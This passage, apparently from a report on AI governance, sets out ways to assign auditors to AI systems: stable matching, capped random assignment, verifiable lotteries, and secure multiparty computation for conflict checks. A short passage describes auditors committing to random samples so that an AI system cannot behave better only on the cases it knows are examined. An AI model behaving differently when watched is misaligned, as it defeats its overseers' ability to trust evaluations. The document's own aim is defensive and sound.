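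Auditors also have their own motives. A consultancy might pick the developer it hopes to win other business from, and a research group might pick the one that offers the most computing power. A developer that obstructs its auditors might be every auditor's last choice, although it may need a strict audit more than the others.

Public fit scores could replace the developers' rankings instead. With the auditors' rankings unchanged, the only stable matching in the example assigns R to system 1, P to system 2 and Q to system 3. If auditors propose and each has a single team, no auditor can gain by misreporting its preferences, and developers have none to submit. Many school systems similarly use exam results or lottery numbers in place of the schools' own preferences.

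Cole and Jangir (2025), in *Distributed Interview Selection for Stable Matching in Large Random Markets*, found that public scores can also leave fewer participants unmatched. If each applicant lists k options, the share of applicants without a place shrinks roughly like e^(−√k) when both sides form private opinions, and much faster, roughly like e^(−k), when schools use only public scores. Both rates exclude the lowest-rated applicants and hold for large random markets. The faster rate also assumes that every school ranks the applicants in the same order, but fit scores rank auditors differently for each system.

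Even with public scores, a system can be left without an auditor. If auditors also prefer the systems that suit them best, the stable matching again leaves system 2 without one. An authority with reliable scores could instead choose the assignment with the highest total fit, which covers all three systems and scores 22, compared with 21 for the stable matching. Taking auditors' preferences into account is useful mainly when auditors can refuse their assignments, because it makes them less likely to do so.

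The authority could also drop rankings and give developers only a veto, for example to keep out an auditor they do not trust with their secrets. Developers could no longer pick a favourite, but they could exclude the auditor they fear most. If each developer in the example vetoed the auditor with the best fit, the only full assignment left would be R for system 1, Q for system 2 and S for system 3, and the total fit would fall from 22 to 15. Developer 2 has only two eligible auditors, so a single veto lets it choose between them.

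A veto does less damage when the list is longer. In the earlier draw among five auditors, vetoing a strict one would raise the lenient one's chance only from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4. But lists will often be shorter, so developers should probably have to justify any veto with a reason that someone else can check.

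## Assigning auditors by a lottery that anyone can check

A lottery assigns auditors regardless of developers' preferences and keeps developers from knowing in advance who will audit them. This makes it harder for a developer to win over its auditor with a consulting contract, free computing power or a job for someone on the auditor's staff, since that takes time and the developer has to know whom to approach.

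Choosing the assignment with the highest total fit gives no such protection. If the fit scores follow from published criteria, anyone can calculate months ahead that P will audit system 1. Keeping the scores secret would hide the result but also stop outsiders from checking it. With a lottery, the authority can publish everything in advance except the random number, which has not yet been generated.

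Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A lottery turns such shopping into a gamble. Suppose that winning over an auditor costs a developer C, and that a lenient report is worth B. If the auditor has a probability p of getting the system, the attempt pays only when

p × B > C

A developer can also try to win over several auditors. If only two are eligible, winning over both guarantees a lenient report, at a cost of 2C. A long list of eligible auditors therefore protects much better than a short one.

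Drawing auditors months ahead lets them plan their work, but once the authority announces the result, the developer has months to try to win over the chosen auditor. Drawing late avoids this, but auditors must then keep staff free for audits they may not get. One compromise is to draw the main auditor early and then, late in the process, draw a smaller team to repeat some of the tests.

The Gujarat trial does not isolate the effect of a lottery. Most research on random assignment comes from computer science conferences, which use it to match reviewers with papers.

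### How capped random assignment works

Large conferences ask reviewers to bid on the papers they want to review, and a program then looks for the assignment with the highest total fit. Some reviewers and their friends have exploited this by bidding on each other's papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping the probability that any given reviewer is assigned any given paper.

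For audits, let p_ij be the probability that system i gets auditor j, and let q_ij be the cap on it. As before, w_ij is the pair's fit, d_i the number of auditors that system i needs and c_j the number of systems that auditor j can take. A program looks for the probabilities that maximise the expected fit,

Σ_i Σ_j w_ij × p_ij

subject to three conditions:

- Σ_j p_ij = d_i for every system i.
- Σ_i p_ij ≤ c_j for every auditor j.
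- 0 ≤ p_ij ≤ q_ij for every pair, with a cap of 0 for ineligible pairs.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. The cap holds even if someone manipulates the fit scores. Increasing Q's score for system 3 from 8 to 100 would raise that pair's probability to its cap but no further.

The three-system example has seven full matchings.

| System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Total fit |
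|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 22 |
| R | P | Q | 21 |
| Q | P | R | 20 |
| P | Q | S | 19 |
| Q | P | S | 17 |
| R | P | S | 16 |
| R | Q | S | 15 |

If the authority drew one of the seven matchings with equal probability, the total fit would average 18.6. Some pairs would still be easy to guess, because P audits system 2 in four of the matchings and S audits system 3 in four.

With every pair capped at one half, the linear program gives a probability of 1/2 to each pair in the top two rows and 0 to all others. The expected fit is 21.5, the highest possible under this cap, because the matching worth 22 can be drawn at most half the time and no other matching is worth more than 21. So the capped draw gives better audits than the uniform draw, and its most likely pair is harder to predict.

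Caps can differ between pairs. If P had an old professional tie to the developer of system 1, the authority could cap that pair at 0.25 and all others at 0.75. The expected fit would fall only to 21.25, but the developer could be fairly confident of getting R.

### From probabilities to a matching

The linear program gives only probabilities, and tossing a separate coin for each system would not work. System 1 would get P or R, system 2 P or Q, and system 3 Q or R. In six of the eight possible outcomes, two systems would get the same auditor.

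The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem solves this problem. In the extended version that Jecmen and colleagues use, it says that any table of probabilities that respects the systems' needs and the auditors' capacities is a weighted mix of complete matchings. Their procedure draws one of these matchings without listing them all:

1. Find a loop of pairs whose probabilities are still fractions. In the example, one runs from system 1 to P, system 2, Q, system 3, R and back to system 1.
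2. Going round the loop, raise and lower the probabilities alternately until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Call the size of this shift a. Shifting the other way round would allow a change of size b.
3. Make the shift of size a with probability b/(a + b), and otherwise the shift of size b. This choice leaves every pair's overall chance as it was.
4. Repeat until only zeros and ones remain.

In the example, both shifts have size 1/2, so one flip of a fair coin decides the whole assignment. Heads gives P to system 1, Q to system 2 and R to system 3, and tails gives R to system 1, P to system 2 and Q to system 3.

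An AI system that needs several auditors should not get two with the same owner. Jecmen and colleagues found a fast way to avoid assigning a paper two peer reviewers from the same group, such as an institution, when each reviewer belongs to only one group. The linear program limits the sum of each group's assignment probabilities for a paper to 1, and the draw never picks two reviewers from the same group.

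### What the cap costs

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from the ICLR 2018 conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With a cap of one half, it kept 90.8% of the highest possible fit. Separating groups of 15 reviewers did not reduce the fit further. They also simulated a reviewer who bids only on one target paper. Under the usual program, a reviewer with the eighth-best fit for the paper would never get it without bidding but could guarantee getting it with a dishonest bid. The cap limited the chance of success to one half.

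A lower fit score does not necessarily mean a worse review, because the scores are only estimates. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, studied a workshop that used a cap of 0.5 and the conference AAAI 2022, which used 0.52. Because the lottery had given many pairs a chance, they could reweight the finished reviews to estimate the results of other rules. They concluded that randomisation had reduced review quality only marginally. However, they measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence, and a poor reviewer may not notice what they missed. An authority could study its own lottery in the same way to learn whether its fit scores predict thorough audits, but this would be slow with few audits a year.

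Random assignment may also make secret deals harder to keep. Xing and Brian (2026, *Looking for Bidding Teammates*) simulated a conference where strangers agree to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. A cap of 0.35 cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 67% to 31%. A reviewer whose partner did not get the paper could no longer tell whether the partner had broken the promise to bid or had bad luck, so Xing and Brian advise organisers to publish the cap. This effect would be weaker in AI auditing. Random assignment could unsettle a deal in which an auditor promises to exaggerate its skills to get a certain system, but once the auditor has the system, the developer can tell from the report whether the auditor was lenient.

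In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 20,000 simulated papers and accounted for links between reviewers. When two reviewers have written papers together, the procedure tends to raise one's probability of being assigned a given paper while lowering the other's. This cut the number of co-author pairs assigned to the same paper from 199 to 26, with no loss of fit between reviewers and papers. An audit authority could use the same procedure for auditors whose staff have worked together.

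| Test | Cap | Share of the highest fit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Jecmen and colleagues, ICLR 2018 data | 0.5 | 90.8% |
| Xing and Brian, simulated conference | 0.35 | 96.8%, honest reviewers only |
| Cui and colleagues, simulated conference, cap alone | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, their full method | 0.9 | 97.4% |
| Three-system example | 0.5 | 97.7% |

The simulated conference lost less fit with a cap of 0.35 than the ICLR data did with a cap of 0.5. The loss depends heavily on how many good substitutes the best reviewer has, so these percentages are a poor guide to AI auditing, where some specialists have almost none.

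A single cap for all pairs can also make assignments less random than they could be. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, give the example of a small conference with three equally suitable reviewers in one field and two in another. The field with two reviewers needs a cap of at least one half. The program may then use probabilities of one half in the other field as well, although one third for each reviewer would produce equally good matches. They propose giving slightly less weight to each further increase in a pair's probability, for instance by replacing p in the objective with p − βp², where β is a small positive number. The program then spreads probability across more reviewers where it can do so with little loss of match quality. NeurIPS, another large conference, used a function of this kind in 2024 and 2025,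 according to Cui and colleagues.

In the three-system example, more randomness would lower the expected fit. If the authority capped the probability of each pairing involving system 1 or system 3 at 0.4, the expected fit would fall from 21.5 to 20, because S would get system 3 in 30% of draws.

### Why small pools limit unpredictability

The cap in the example cannot go below one half, because system 2 has only two eligible auditors. In general, a system that needs d auditors and has n eligible ones needs a cap of at least d/n. Jecmen and colleagues ran into this limit with a dataset of 24 reviewers, where each paper needed three. A cap of 0.1 would have allowed each paper only 2.4 reviewers on average, so no valid assignment existed. AI has about as many auditors in total and far fewer for any one specialty, and if only one is eligible, a lottery has no choice to randomize.

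Adding auditors helps, but a low cap greatly reduces the expected fit unless the new auditors are well suited to the systems. Suppose a fifth auditor, T, joins with a fit of 6 for system 2. Each system now has at least three eligible auditors, so a cap of one third is possible. That cap requires the authority to use every eligible pair equally, including S for system 3, and the expected fit drops to 19.3, whereas it would still be 21.5 with a cap of one half.

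Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how the size of the pool affects collusion. If a paper gets R reviewers at random from a pool of A, and m of them are allies of the author, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is at most

R × m / A

In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. This rose to 71% when the conference granted 30% of the ring members' bids before drawing the other reviewers. If m ring members bid on a paper and each bid is granted with probability π, the chance that at least one of them reviews it is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool.

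An authority should not let auditors request particular developers before a draw. The pool of AI auditors is too small to make a friendly match unlikely, and requests would make one more likely. If three friendly auditors each asked to audit a developer's system and the authority granted one request in ten, the developer would have at least a 27% chance of getting one of them.

Using more auditors per system helps if they report separately. Suppose two of five eligible auditors are lenient. A single draw picks a lenient one 40% of the time. Drawing three requires three audits instead of one, but lenient auditors then form a majority in only 30% of draws, and every draw includes at least one strict auditor who can contradict them.

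### What to publish before the draw

To stop an operator from repeating the draw until the result suits, the authority has to publish the following before anyone can know the random number:

- the eligible pairs, their fit scores and their caps
- the exact program, including how it breaks ties
- the source of the random number and the time it will appear
- the rule that turns the number into a matching, such as "even means heads"

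The rule for ties matters because a linear program can have many equally good solutions. An operator free to choose among them could pick the one that gives a lenient auditor the best chance. An operator could similarly exploit the freedom to choose the order in which the drawing procedure handles its loops.

If the list contains secrets, the authority can publish a commitment to it instead. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can read the list from it, and binding, meaning the authority cannot change the list later. It is usually a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the list together with some random padding.

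Commitments can protect the testing as well as the choice of auditor. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), an auditor commits to a random sample of an AI system's future cases before they arrive. The system cannot distinguish the cases the auditor will examine from the rest, so it cannot behave better only on those. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

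### Commit and reveal

Developers, auditors and outsiders can produce the random number together. Robinson (2018), in *Decentralised Random Number Generation*, describes the usual method:

1. Each participant picks a random number in private and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Once all the commitments are in, everyone reveals their numbers, and anyone can check them against the commitments.
3. A fixed rule combines the numbers, for example by adding them and keeping the last digits.

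If everyone reveals their number, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one participant picked at random and kept the number secret until then. But the last participant to reveal learns the result before anyone else and can withhold their number if they dislike the result.

Suppose the developer of system 1 reveals its number last and wants R, which it gets if the coin shows tails. If revealing its number would make the result heads, it claims a computer failure instead. The others then combine the remaining numbers, which amounts to a second toss. This raises the developer's chance of getting R from 1/2 to 3/4. Two developers working together could choose among four results, which would raise the chance to at least 7/8.

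*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) discusses several remedies. One is to rely on reputation, since participants who often fail to reveal their numbers look unreliable. This does little to deter a developer that needs a favourable draw only once. Another is a deposit that participants forfeit if they withhold their number. In the example, a developer that withholds after heads has a 1/2 chance of getting R, so the deposit must exceed half of what R is worth to it. If a lenient audit were worth $100 million, the deposit would have to exceed $50 million, which few auditors or universities could match.

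A time-lock removes the need for deposits. Each participant publishes their number inside a puzzle that any computer can solve, but only after at least an hour, and everyone must reveal their number within five minutes. Nobody can solve the puzzles in time to decide whether to withhold, and the others can recover a missing number by solving its puzzle. This assumes that no participant can solve the puzzles much faster than that. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that in designs of this type, a participant who withholds after everyone else has revealed still learns the result immediately, while the others must wait for the puzzle to be solved. In an audit lottery, this would give the developer only a short head start in approaching its auditor.

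*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) instead randomises the order in which participants reveal, so a developer can no longer plan to be last, although someone will still be last.

### Beacons and verifiable random functions

The authority could also use a beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed a format for beacons. A single operator could know the numbers in advance, so developers who distrust the US government might not accept a beacon that it runs alone. The NIST format therefore has a field in which a beacon can commit to an upcoming number, which lets users combine several beacons.

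A threshold beacon divides the job of generating a random number among several organisations so that no small group controls the result. The idea comes from secret sharing, in which a secret number can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Anyone with two points on the line can find the number, but one point gives no information about it. More complicated curves can require any number of points. Robinson uses this technique so that if someone withholds a number, the other participants can reconstruct it.

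In the beacon of the blockchain project DFINITY, which inspired Robinson, each member holds a share of a key for digital signatures. Suppose seven organisations run such a beacon and any four can sign. Four members sign the current round's number, and their combined signature is hashed to produce the random number. Each round has only one valid signature, whichever four sign, and anyone can verify it with the group's public key. The beacon keeps working if three members fail or refuse to sign, but any four can block the draw by refusing, or collude to calculate future numbers in advance. The members should therefore be organisations with different interests, such as universities in several countries, a consumer group and a standards body.

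A verifiable random function (VRF) needs only one key holder. The holder puts in a public value and gets a number that looks random, with a proof that it is the only correct output for that input and key. Anyone can check the proof, but only the holder can calculate the number beforehand, so a holder who also controls the input could manipulate the result. For example, an agency that used its list of auditors as the input could change a comma and try again until it liked the result. With ten versions of the list, it would have a 99.9% chance of getting the auditor it wants for system 1.

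The draw is safer if the holder fixes its key and the list of auditors first and then uses a later beacon number as the input. Neither the holder nor the beacon's members could then predict the result alone. The holder could still refuse to publish an unwelcome number, so this works best when the holder has no stake in the draw.

Auditors could also each hold a VRF key and learn privately whether they had been chosen to audit a system, which would hide the winner from the developer until the audit began. However, the draws would be independent, so if each of five auditors had a 1 in 5 chance, nobody would win 33% of the time and two or more would win 26% of the time. A winner who did not want the job could also keep quiet.

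| Method | What it assumes | What can still go wrong | What an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit and reveal | One participant picks at random, and everyone reveals | The last to reveal can withhold | Each number matches its commitment |
| Commit and reveal with time-locks | Nobody can solve the puzzles early | Someone may learn the result before the others | The same, plus the solution to any puzzle left unopened |
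| Threshold beacon | Too few members collude to predict or block the number | Colluding members can leak future numbers | The group's signature on the announced round |
| VRF | The holder fixed its key first and cannot choose the input | The holder can refuse to publish | The proof for the announced input |

A threshold beacon looks most suitable for AI audits because developers and auditors don't help produce the number, so they can't affect the draw by withholding a contribution. To check a draw, an outsider compares the published list with the fingerprint logged beforehand, verifies the beacon's signature and runs the program. In the example, an even number must assign P to system 1, so any other announcement would show that the operator had not followed the program. This check cannot detect false entries in the list.

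A developer could also seek another draw by withdrawing its system and entering a slightly altered version. If each auditor's chance of selection is capped at one half, three draws would give the developer up to an 87.5% chance of getting its preferred auditor at least once. The rules should therefore apply the first result to any successor to the same system until the next scheduled draw.

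## Computing the assignment from information nobody reveals

Anyone can check a lottery if the list of eligible pairs is public. But drawing up the list requires facts that developers and auditors want to keep secret, such as who has invested in whom and when a model will be ready. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have developed ways to compute with such facts without collecting them in one place.

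### What each side wants to hide

A developer may want to hide its release dates, its systems' weak points, the existence of a system, and the identities of its confidential investors and partners. An auditor needs to protect its unpublished tests and may also want to hide its client list. It may want to hide its spare capacity because clients could use that information to bargain over fees, and its ranking of developers because it could offend those near the bottom.

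A matching needs much less than this.

| Secret | What the computation needs |
|---|---|
| An unreleased system | One entry, which can carry a number instead of a name |
| Its release date | The weeks in which the audit has to take place |
| Its known weaknesses | The specialties the audit needs |
| The developer's investors and partners | Whether any of them has a tie to a given auditor |
| The auditor's test methods | Nothing, if the register already records its competence |
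| Its spare capacity | How many systems it can take, and when |
| Its clients | Whether the rules forbid it to serve this developer as well |
| Its ranking of developers | The order, if the scheme uses preferences at all |

Participants should enter only what the right-hand column lists, since the computation cannot leak information that nobody enters. Even the number of entries can be revealing, because a developer that enters two systems instead of its usual one probably has a launch coming. To hide this, every developer could submit the same number of entries and leave most blank. The computation would skip the blanks without revealing which they were.

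### Calculating with shares

Secure multiparty computation often starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares and gives each piece to a different computer. Suppose auditor P has 9 free weeks, and a developer, an evaluator and a university each run one computer. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. P picks two shares at random, 37 and 58, and chooses the last one so that the total comes to 9:

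37 + 58 + 15 = 110 = 9 (mod 101)

If the developer and the evaluator secretly combine their shares, they get 95. This doesn't reveal the 9, because the university's share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different answer. Recovering the 9 requires all three shares.

The computers can add two numbers without exchanging messages. Suppose auditor Q has 12 free weeks and splits the 12 into shares of 80, 44 and 90. Each computer adds the two shares it holds, which gives 16, 1 and 4. These are shares of 21, the auditors' combined free weeks, although no computer has received the 9 or the 12.

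Multiplying takes some preparation. The computers jointly create shares of two random numbers and their product, without any of them learning the numbers. Say these are 20, 33 and 54, since 20 × 33 = 660 = 54 (mod 101). If P has a team of 5 people for its 9 weeks, the computers can find shares of the total person-weeks. They subtract the random numbers from the real ones and reveal only the differences:

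9 − 20 = 90 and 5 − 33 = 73 (mod 101)

Revealing these is safe, because subtracting an unknown random number makes every result equally likely. The product then follows from

9 × 5 = 54 + 90 × 33 + 73 × 20 + 90 × 73 = 45 (mod 101)

The numbers 90 and 73 are now public, so no term on the right multiplies two secrets together. Each computer can therefore work out its share of the answer alone.

Comparing is harder, because a share doesn't reveal whether the hidden number is large or small. Suppose system 1 needs 8 weeks, and the computers must check whether P has enough time. They subtract 8 from P's 9 free weeks and hold shares of the result, 1. If P had only 7 free weeks, they would hold shares of −1, which is 100 modulo 101. So as long as the quantities are small, a result of 50 or less means that P has enough time, and a larger result means that it doesn't. Doubling the result modulo 101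 gives an even number in the first case (1 becomes 2) and an odd number in the second (100 becomes 200, which is 99 modulo 101).

To test whether the doubled number is even, the computers add a random number, say 60, whose binary digits they hold as shares. They reveal only the total, 62. They then compare 62 with the random number digit by digit, still using shares, to test whether the addition wrapped past 101. The addition did not wrap, and 62 and 60 are both even, so the doubled number is even and P has time. The computers hold this answer as shares of a 1, so none of them learns it.

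A single comparison can take dozens of multiplications and several rounds of messages, which makes comparisons expensive. Their answers are useful, though, because they can steer the rest of the calculation. If c is a shared 0 or 1, the computers can calculate

z = c × (x − y) + y

which equals x when c is 1 and y when c is 0. Mondal, Panda and colleagues, in *Fast and Secure Oblivious Stable Matching over Arithmetic Circuits*, use this formula throughout a private version of deferred acceptance. When a developer proposes to an auditor, the computers rewrite the auditor's provisional partner whether or not it has changed, so nobody can tell if the proposal succeeded.

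Secret sharing alone does not stop a computer's operator from cheating. If the university added 5 to its computer's share, P's 9 free weeks would become 14 and nobody would notice. The simplest protocols assume that the operators are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the rules but try to learn what they can. Protocols with malicious security add checks that expose an altered share, but they need more computing.

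### Checking for conflicts of interest

Suppose the rules bar an auditor that owns shares in any of a developer's commercial partners, and some of these partnerships are confidential. The auditor has a list of investments and the developer has a list of partners, and neither wants to show its list to the other. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

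It would not be enough for both sides to hash the company names and compare the results. The developer could hash the name of every listed company and look for matches with the auditor's list. A standard method adds secret keys:

1. Both sides turn each company name into a number by the same public rule. Say Company X becomes 5.
2. The auditor raises its numbers to a secret power, say 3, and the developer raises its numbers to another, say 7. Modulo 101, the auditor gets 5³ = 24 for Company X and the developer gets 5⁷ = 52.
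3. They exchange the results and apply their own powers to each other's numbers. The auditor gets 52³ = 16 and the developer gets 24⁷ = 16.
4. They compare the final numbers. Company X gives 16 on both sides because the order of the powers makes no difference, so a match means that the company is on both lists.

Real versions use far larger numbers, which makes it infeasible to work out the other side's secret power.

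This method still reveals more than a matching needs, since at least one side learns which company they have in common. The three computers could instead receive both lists as shares. If the auditor's holdings are a_1, a_2 and so on, and the developer's partners are b_1, b_2 and so on, they calculate the product of all the differences:

Π_k Π_l (a_k − b_l)

When the modulus is a prime number such as 101, this product is zero only if one of the differences is zero, meaning a company is on both lists. The computers can test for zero and keep the answer as shares. They then combine it with the checks on dates, clearances and capacity, and reveal only whether the pair is eligible. If it isn't, neither side learns whether the reason was a shareholding or a full calendar.

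The check finds only exact matches. An auditor that holds the shares through a fund would pass, and so would one that lists the parent company when the developer lists a subsidiary. To prevent this, everyone would have to use the same official company numbers and include parents, subsidiaries and the contents of funds. If the rule allows small holdings, participants would also have to list the amounts, which the computers could compare with the limit. A conflict that a participant leaves off its list stays hidden unless someone inspects its books.

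### Private stable matching since 2006

Cryptographers have studied matching by preferences more than the other ways of assigning auditors. In *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage*, Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Figiel and colleagues (2026) call a matching procedure private if an attacker learns only what follows from the final matching and the preferences of participants the attacker controls.

*A Private Stable Matching Algorithm* (Golle, 2006) proposes having several independent authorities run deferred acceptance on encrypted preferences. The result is correct and private as long as a majority of the authorities are honest. The authorities repeatedly shuffle and re-encrypt the entries so that nobody can follow one participant's proposals. *Toward Practical Secure Stable Matching* (Riazi, Songhori and colleagues, 2017) explains that they also add fake participants to keep the number of unmatched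 participants constant, so that this number reveals nothing.

Golle wanted to prevent manipulation as well as protect privacy. Auditor Q's lie in the earlier example depended on guessing how the others ranked each other. Keeping the rankings secret makes such a lie riskier, and Mondal and colleagues argue that participants then have good reason to be honest. Their argument is less convincing for AI audits, because auditors who know all the developers may guess the rankings well.

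In 2007, Matthew Franklin, Mark Gondree and Payman Mohassel found that Golle's protocol takes about n² rounds in the worst case, where n is the number of participants on each side. Golle had expected about n. The number of computationally intensive cryptographic operations then grows like n⁵, which they reduced to roughly n⁴. For 32 participants on each side, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the number of operations from 34 million to 1 million. *Secure Stable Matching at Scale*, by Doerner, Evans and shelat, reports that nobody had implemented either design by 2016.

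The early implementations they review were slow. Tadanori Teruya and Jun Sakuma needed over 8 minutes to match four participants a side on mobile devices in 2013. A year later, Marcel Keller and Peter Scholl matched 128 a side in about 2.5 hours, plus an estimated 1,000 processor-days of preparation. Samee Zahur and others later needed more than 33 hours for 512 a side.

Doerner and colleagues cut this to under 48 minutes. In their protocol, each participant splits its preferences, one binary digit at a time, between two representatives, who must not collude. To submit a 1, the participant sends one representative a random digit and the other the opposite digit. To submit a 0, it sends both the same random digit. Neither representative can tell from the digit it receives whether the participant submitted a 0 or a 1. Splitting preferences this way takes almost no effort or special software,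 so a small audit firm could easily take part.

The representatives then use a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the matching program. One representative breaks the program into simple logic gates and gives every wire between them two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It turns each gate into a small table of encrypted results. The other representative has only one key for each wire, so it can open only one line in each table, and it doesn't know whether the key it finds there stands for 0 or 1. It works through the circuit this way, and the two decode only the final matching.

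The encryption does not hide which part of memory the program reads, which can also reveal preferences. When an auditor rejects a developer, for example, the program moves to the next name on that developer's list. Reading all the lists at every step would hide this but take far too long in a big market. Doerner and colleagues instead shuffle all the lists together and give each entry an encrypted pointer to the next entry on its list. The program reads each entry at most once, so the representatives see only jumps to random places.

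They also simulated the American medical match of 2016, with 35,476 applicants and 4,836 hospital programmes. The simulation took 18.2 hours and cost less than $16 in rented computing. It used random preferences because the real ones are confidential, but this did not affect the running time. The program can handle unequal numbers of applicants and places, short preference lists, and hospitals with several places, so it could handle auditors with several teams. It cannot handle couples who apply together, and presumably cannot handle AI systems that need a team of specialists.

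Mondal and colleagues secret-share the preferences among three computers and protect against a computer that cheats. With their type of sharing, two of the three computers could still read the preferences if they colluded.

| Protocol | What participants must trust | Participants per side | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golle | A majority of the authorities | No test by 2016 | – |
| Doerner and colleagues | Two representatives that follow the rules and do not collude | 512 | Under 48 minutes |
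| | | 1,024 | 3.8 hours |
| Riazi and colleagues | The same | 8 | 0.009 seconds |
| | | 128 | 5.4 minutes |
| Mondal and colleagues | At least two of the three computers are honest | 16 | 3 seconds |
| | | 32 | 10 seconds |
| | | 64 | 36 seconds |

Stopping as soon as the matching is complete cut Riazi and colleagues' running time for 128 participants a side from 5.4 minutes to 13 seconds. But it can reveal the number of proposals. The earlier example took four proposals for three developers, so everyone would learn that an auditor had turned one developer down. If it had taken three, everyone would know that all the developers got their first choice. Doerner and colleagues avoid revealing the number of proposals by always running the maximum number of rounds, with dummy steps at the end. Mondal and colleagues' program checks after each round whether anyone is still unmatched, so the number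 of rounds becomes public.

### Whether the cost matters in a market of tens

The computation is easily fast enough for AI audits. It took ten seconds for 32 participants a side, and the assignment happens only a few times a year. If the sides are unequal, an authority could fill the shorter one with dummy entries. The test machines were close together, though, and a message took only 0.15 milliseconds. Between continents it might take 100 milliseconds, nearly 700 times as long. Even if the test machines had spent the whole ten seconds waiting for messages, matching between continents would still take less than two hours. With so few participants, there is also no reason to stop early, which would leak the number of proposals.

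These times are for stable matching, which is hard to defend in a compulsory scheme. The capped lottery looks more suitable, but it involves solving a linear program on shares. That is a different calculation, so the benchmarks are a poor guide to how long it would take.

It is easier to compute only the list of eligible pairs in private, then publish the list and hold the lottery in public. If there are 36 auditors with 20 holdings each, and 10 systems whose developers have 50 confidential partners each, checking one pair means comparing 1,000 combinations of company numbers. With 32-bit numbers, a garbled circuit needs about 32,000 gates per pair, or 11.5 million for all 360 pairs. The machines that Doerner and colleagues used processed about 3.7 million gates a second, so the conflict checks would take roughly three seconds. Checking dates and capacity would add little time.

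The expensive part is the organisation around the computers. Developers and auditors would have to agree on a program and pay specialists to inspect it. They would also have to find operators they don't expect to collude, which is difficult in a field where most people know each other. Mistakes are also harder to correct. A clerk would notice if an auditor claimed to have 90 free weeks this year instead of 9, but the computers would accept it unless someone had programmed a limit.

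Participants could avoid relying on outside operators by each running their own computer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of protocols for privately matching orders on financial markets, describes two systems of this kind, FutureMEX and Renegade. Because each party to the computation represents its own order, privacy does not depend on anyone else's honesty. Most of the survey's 14 protocols based on secure multiparty computation instead require that a certain number of the parties do not collude. But if dozens of auditors and developers all took part, any one of them could stop the computation by switching off its computer, and a developer that wanted to delay its audit might do so.

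### Letting a broker compute and checking the result

A broker could also keep computing the matching while someone else checks its work. Homomorphic encryption lets the checker do this without seeing the preferences, because it allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The encryption that Golle used can only add encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can carry out any calculation, but much more slowly.

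Checking that a matching is stable takes less work than finding a stable one. The three-system example has eight eligible pairs, three of which are in the matching. For each of the other five, the checker tests whether both members prefer each other to their current assignments. This takes at most two comparisons per pair, or ten in total.

The broker still sees everyone's preferences in this arrangement, and a correct result can still favour one side. In the example, the stable matching that developers prefer and the one that auditors prefer would both pass the check. The rules must therefore determine a single result, and the checker must verify that the broker followed them. Anyone who holds the whole decryption key could also read every entry, so several organisations should each hold part of it.

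A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check the broker's computation. Nexus, which makes software for such proofs, has published a demonstration with 10 employers and 8 job candidates. The matching program and the result are public, and the rankings stay private. The broker attaches a proof that running the program on some set of rankings gives this result.

As Nexus acknowledges, those rankings may not be the ones that participants submitted. A dishonest broker could justify any matching by inventing rankings in which everyone puts their assigned partner first. Nexus suggests that each participant submit a secret passphrase with its ranking. The program then publishes a hash of the two together, which the participant can compare with a hash it computes itself. This works well if participants check, and most probably would when there are only a few dozen organisations with a lot at stake.

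### Enclaves and the "auditor in a box"

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the program running in the enclave. Before sending anything, developers and auditors compare this fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. They then encrypt their entries so that only the enclave can read them. The program works on unencrypted numbers inside the enclave at nearly normal speed, so matching a few dozen participants is almost instantaneous and even the capped lottery is easy to run.

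The participants have to trust the company that made the chip and trust that nobody has found a way around its protections. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for instance by measuring how long a calculation takes. A secret-sharing protocol does not have this single point of failure as long as its operators use different hardware.

An enclave can also run a language model, which could judge questions too vague for ordinary code, such as whether Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is a significant conflict of interest. In a design called an "auditor in a box", both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the model, its instructions and the form of the answer. They send their contracts to the enclave, where the model reads them, and the enclave releases only a yes or a no. An open-source prototype exists. The model should be an open one that both sides can test beforehand, although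 this also lets a dishonest participant practise fooling it.

Model judgements can be wrong, so the design needs an appeals process. A developer or auditor that thinks the model has wrongly reported a conflict could submit further evidence to the enclave. It would be safer for the model to clear only the obvious cases and send the rest to an official, who would then see a few contracts instead of all of them.

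The makers of these tools also have their own interests. Google publishes open models and would be subject to audits. An enclave large enough to run a capable model would probably use NVIDIA processors, and NVIDIA signed the White House accord alongside the leading developers. Rival developers might object to these tools, although these interests are not evidence of a hidden back door.

| Method | Who can see the confidential entries | What participants must trust | What an outsider can check |
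|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | Nobody, unless too many operators collude | The operators' independence, and their honesty in the weaker versions | Little, unless the operators add a proof |
| Homomorphic check | The broker, and anyone with the full decryption key | The broker's secrecy, the key holders and the checker | The checker's statement |
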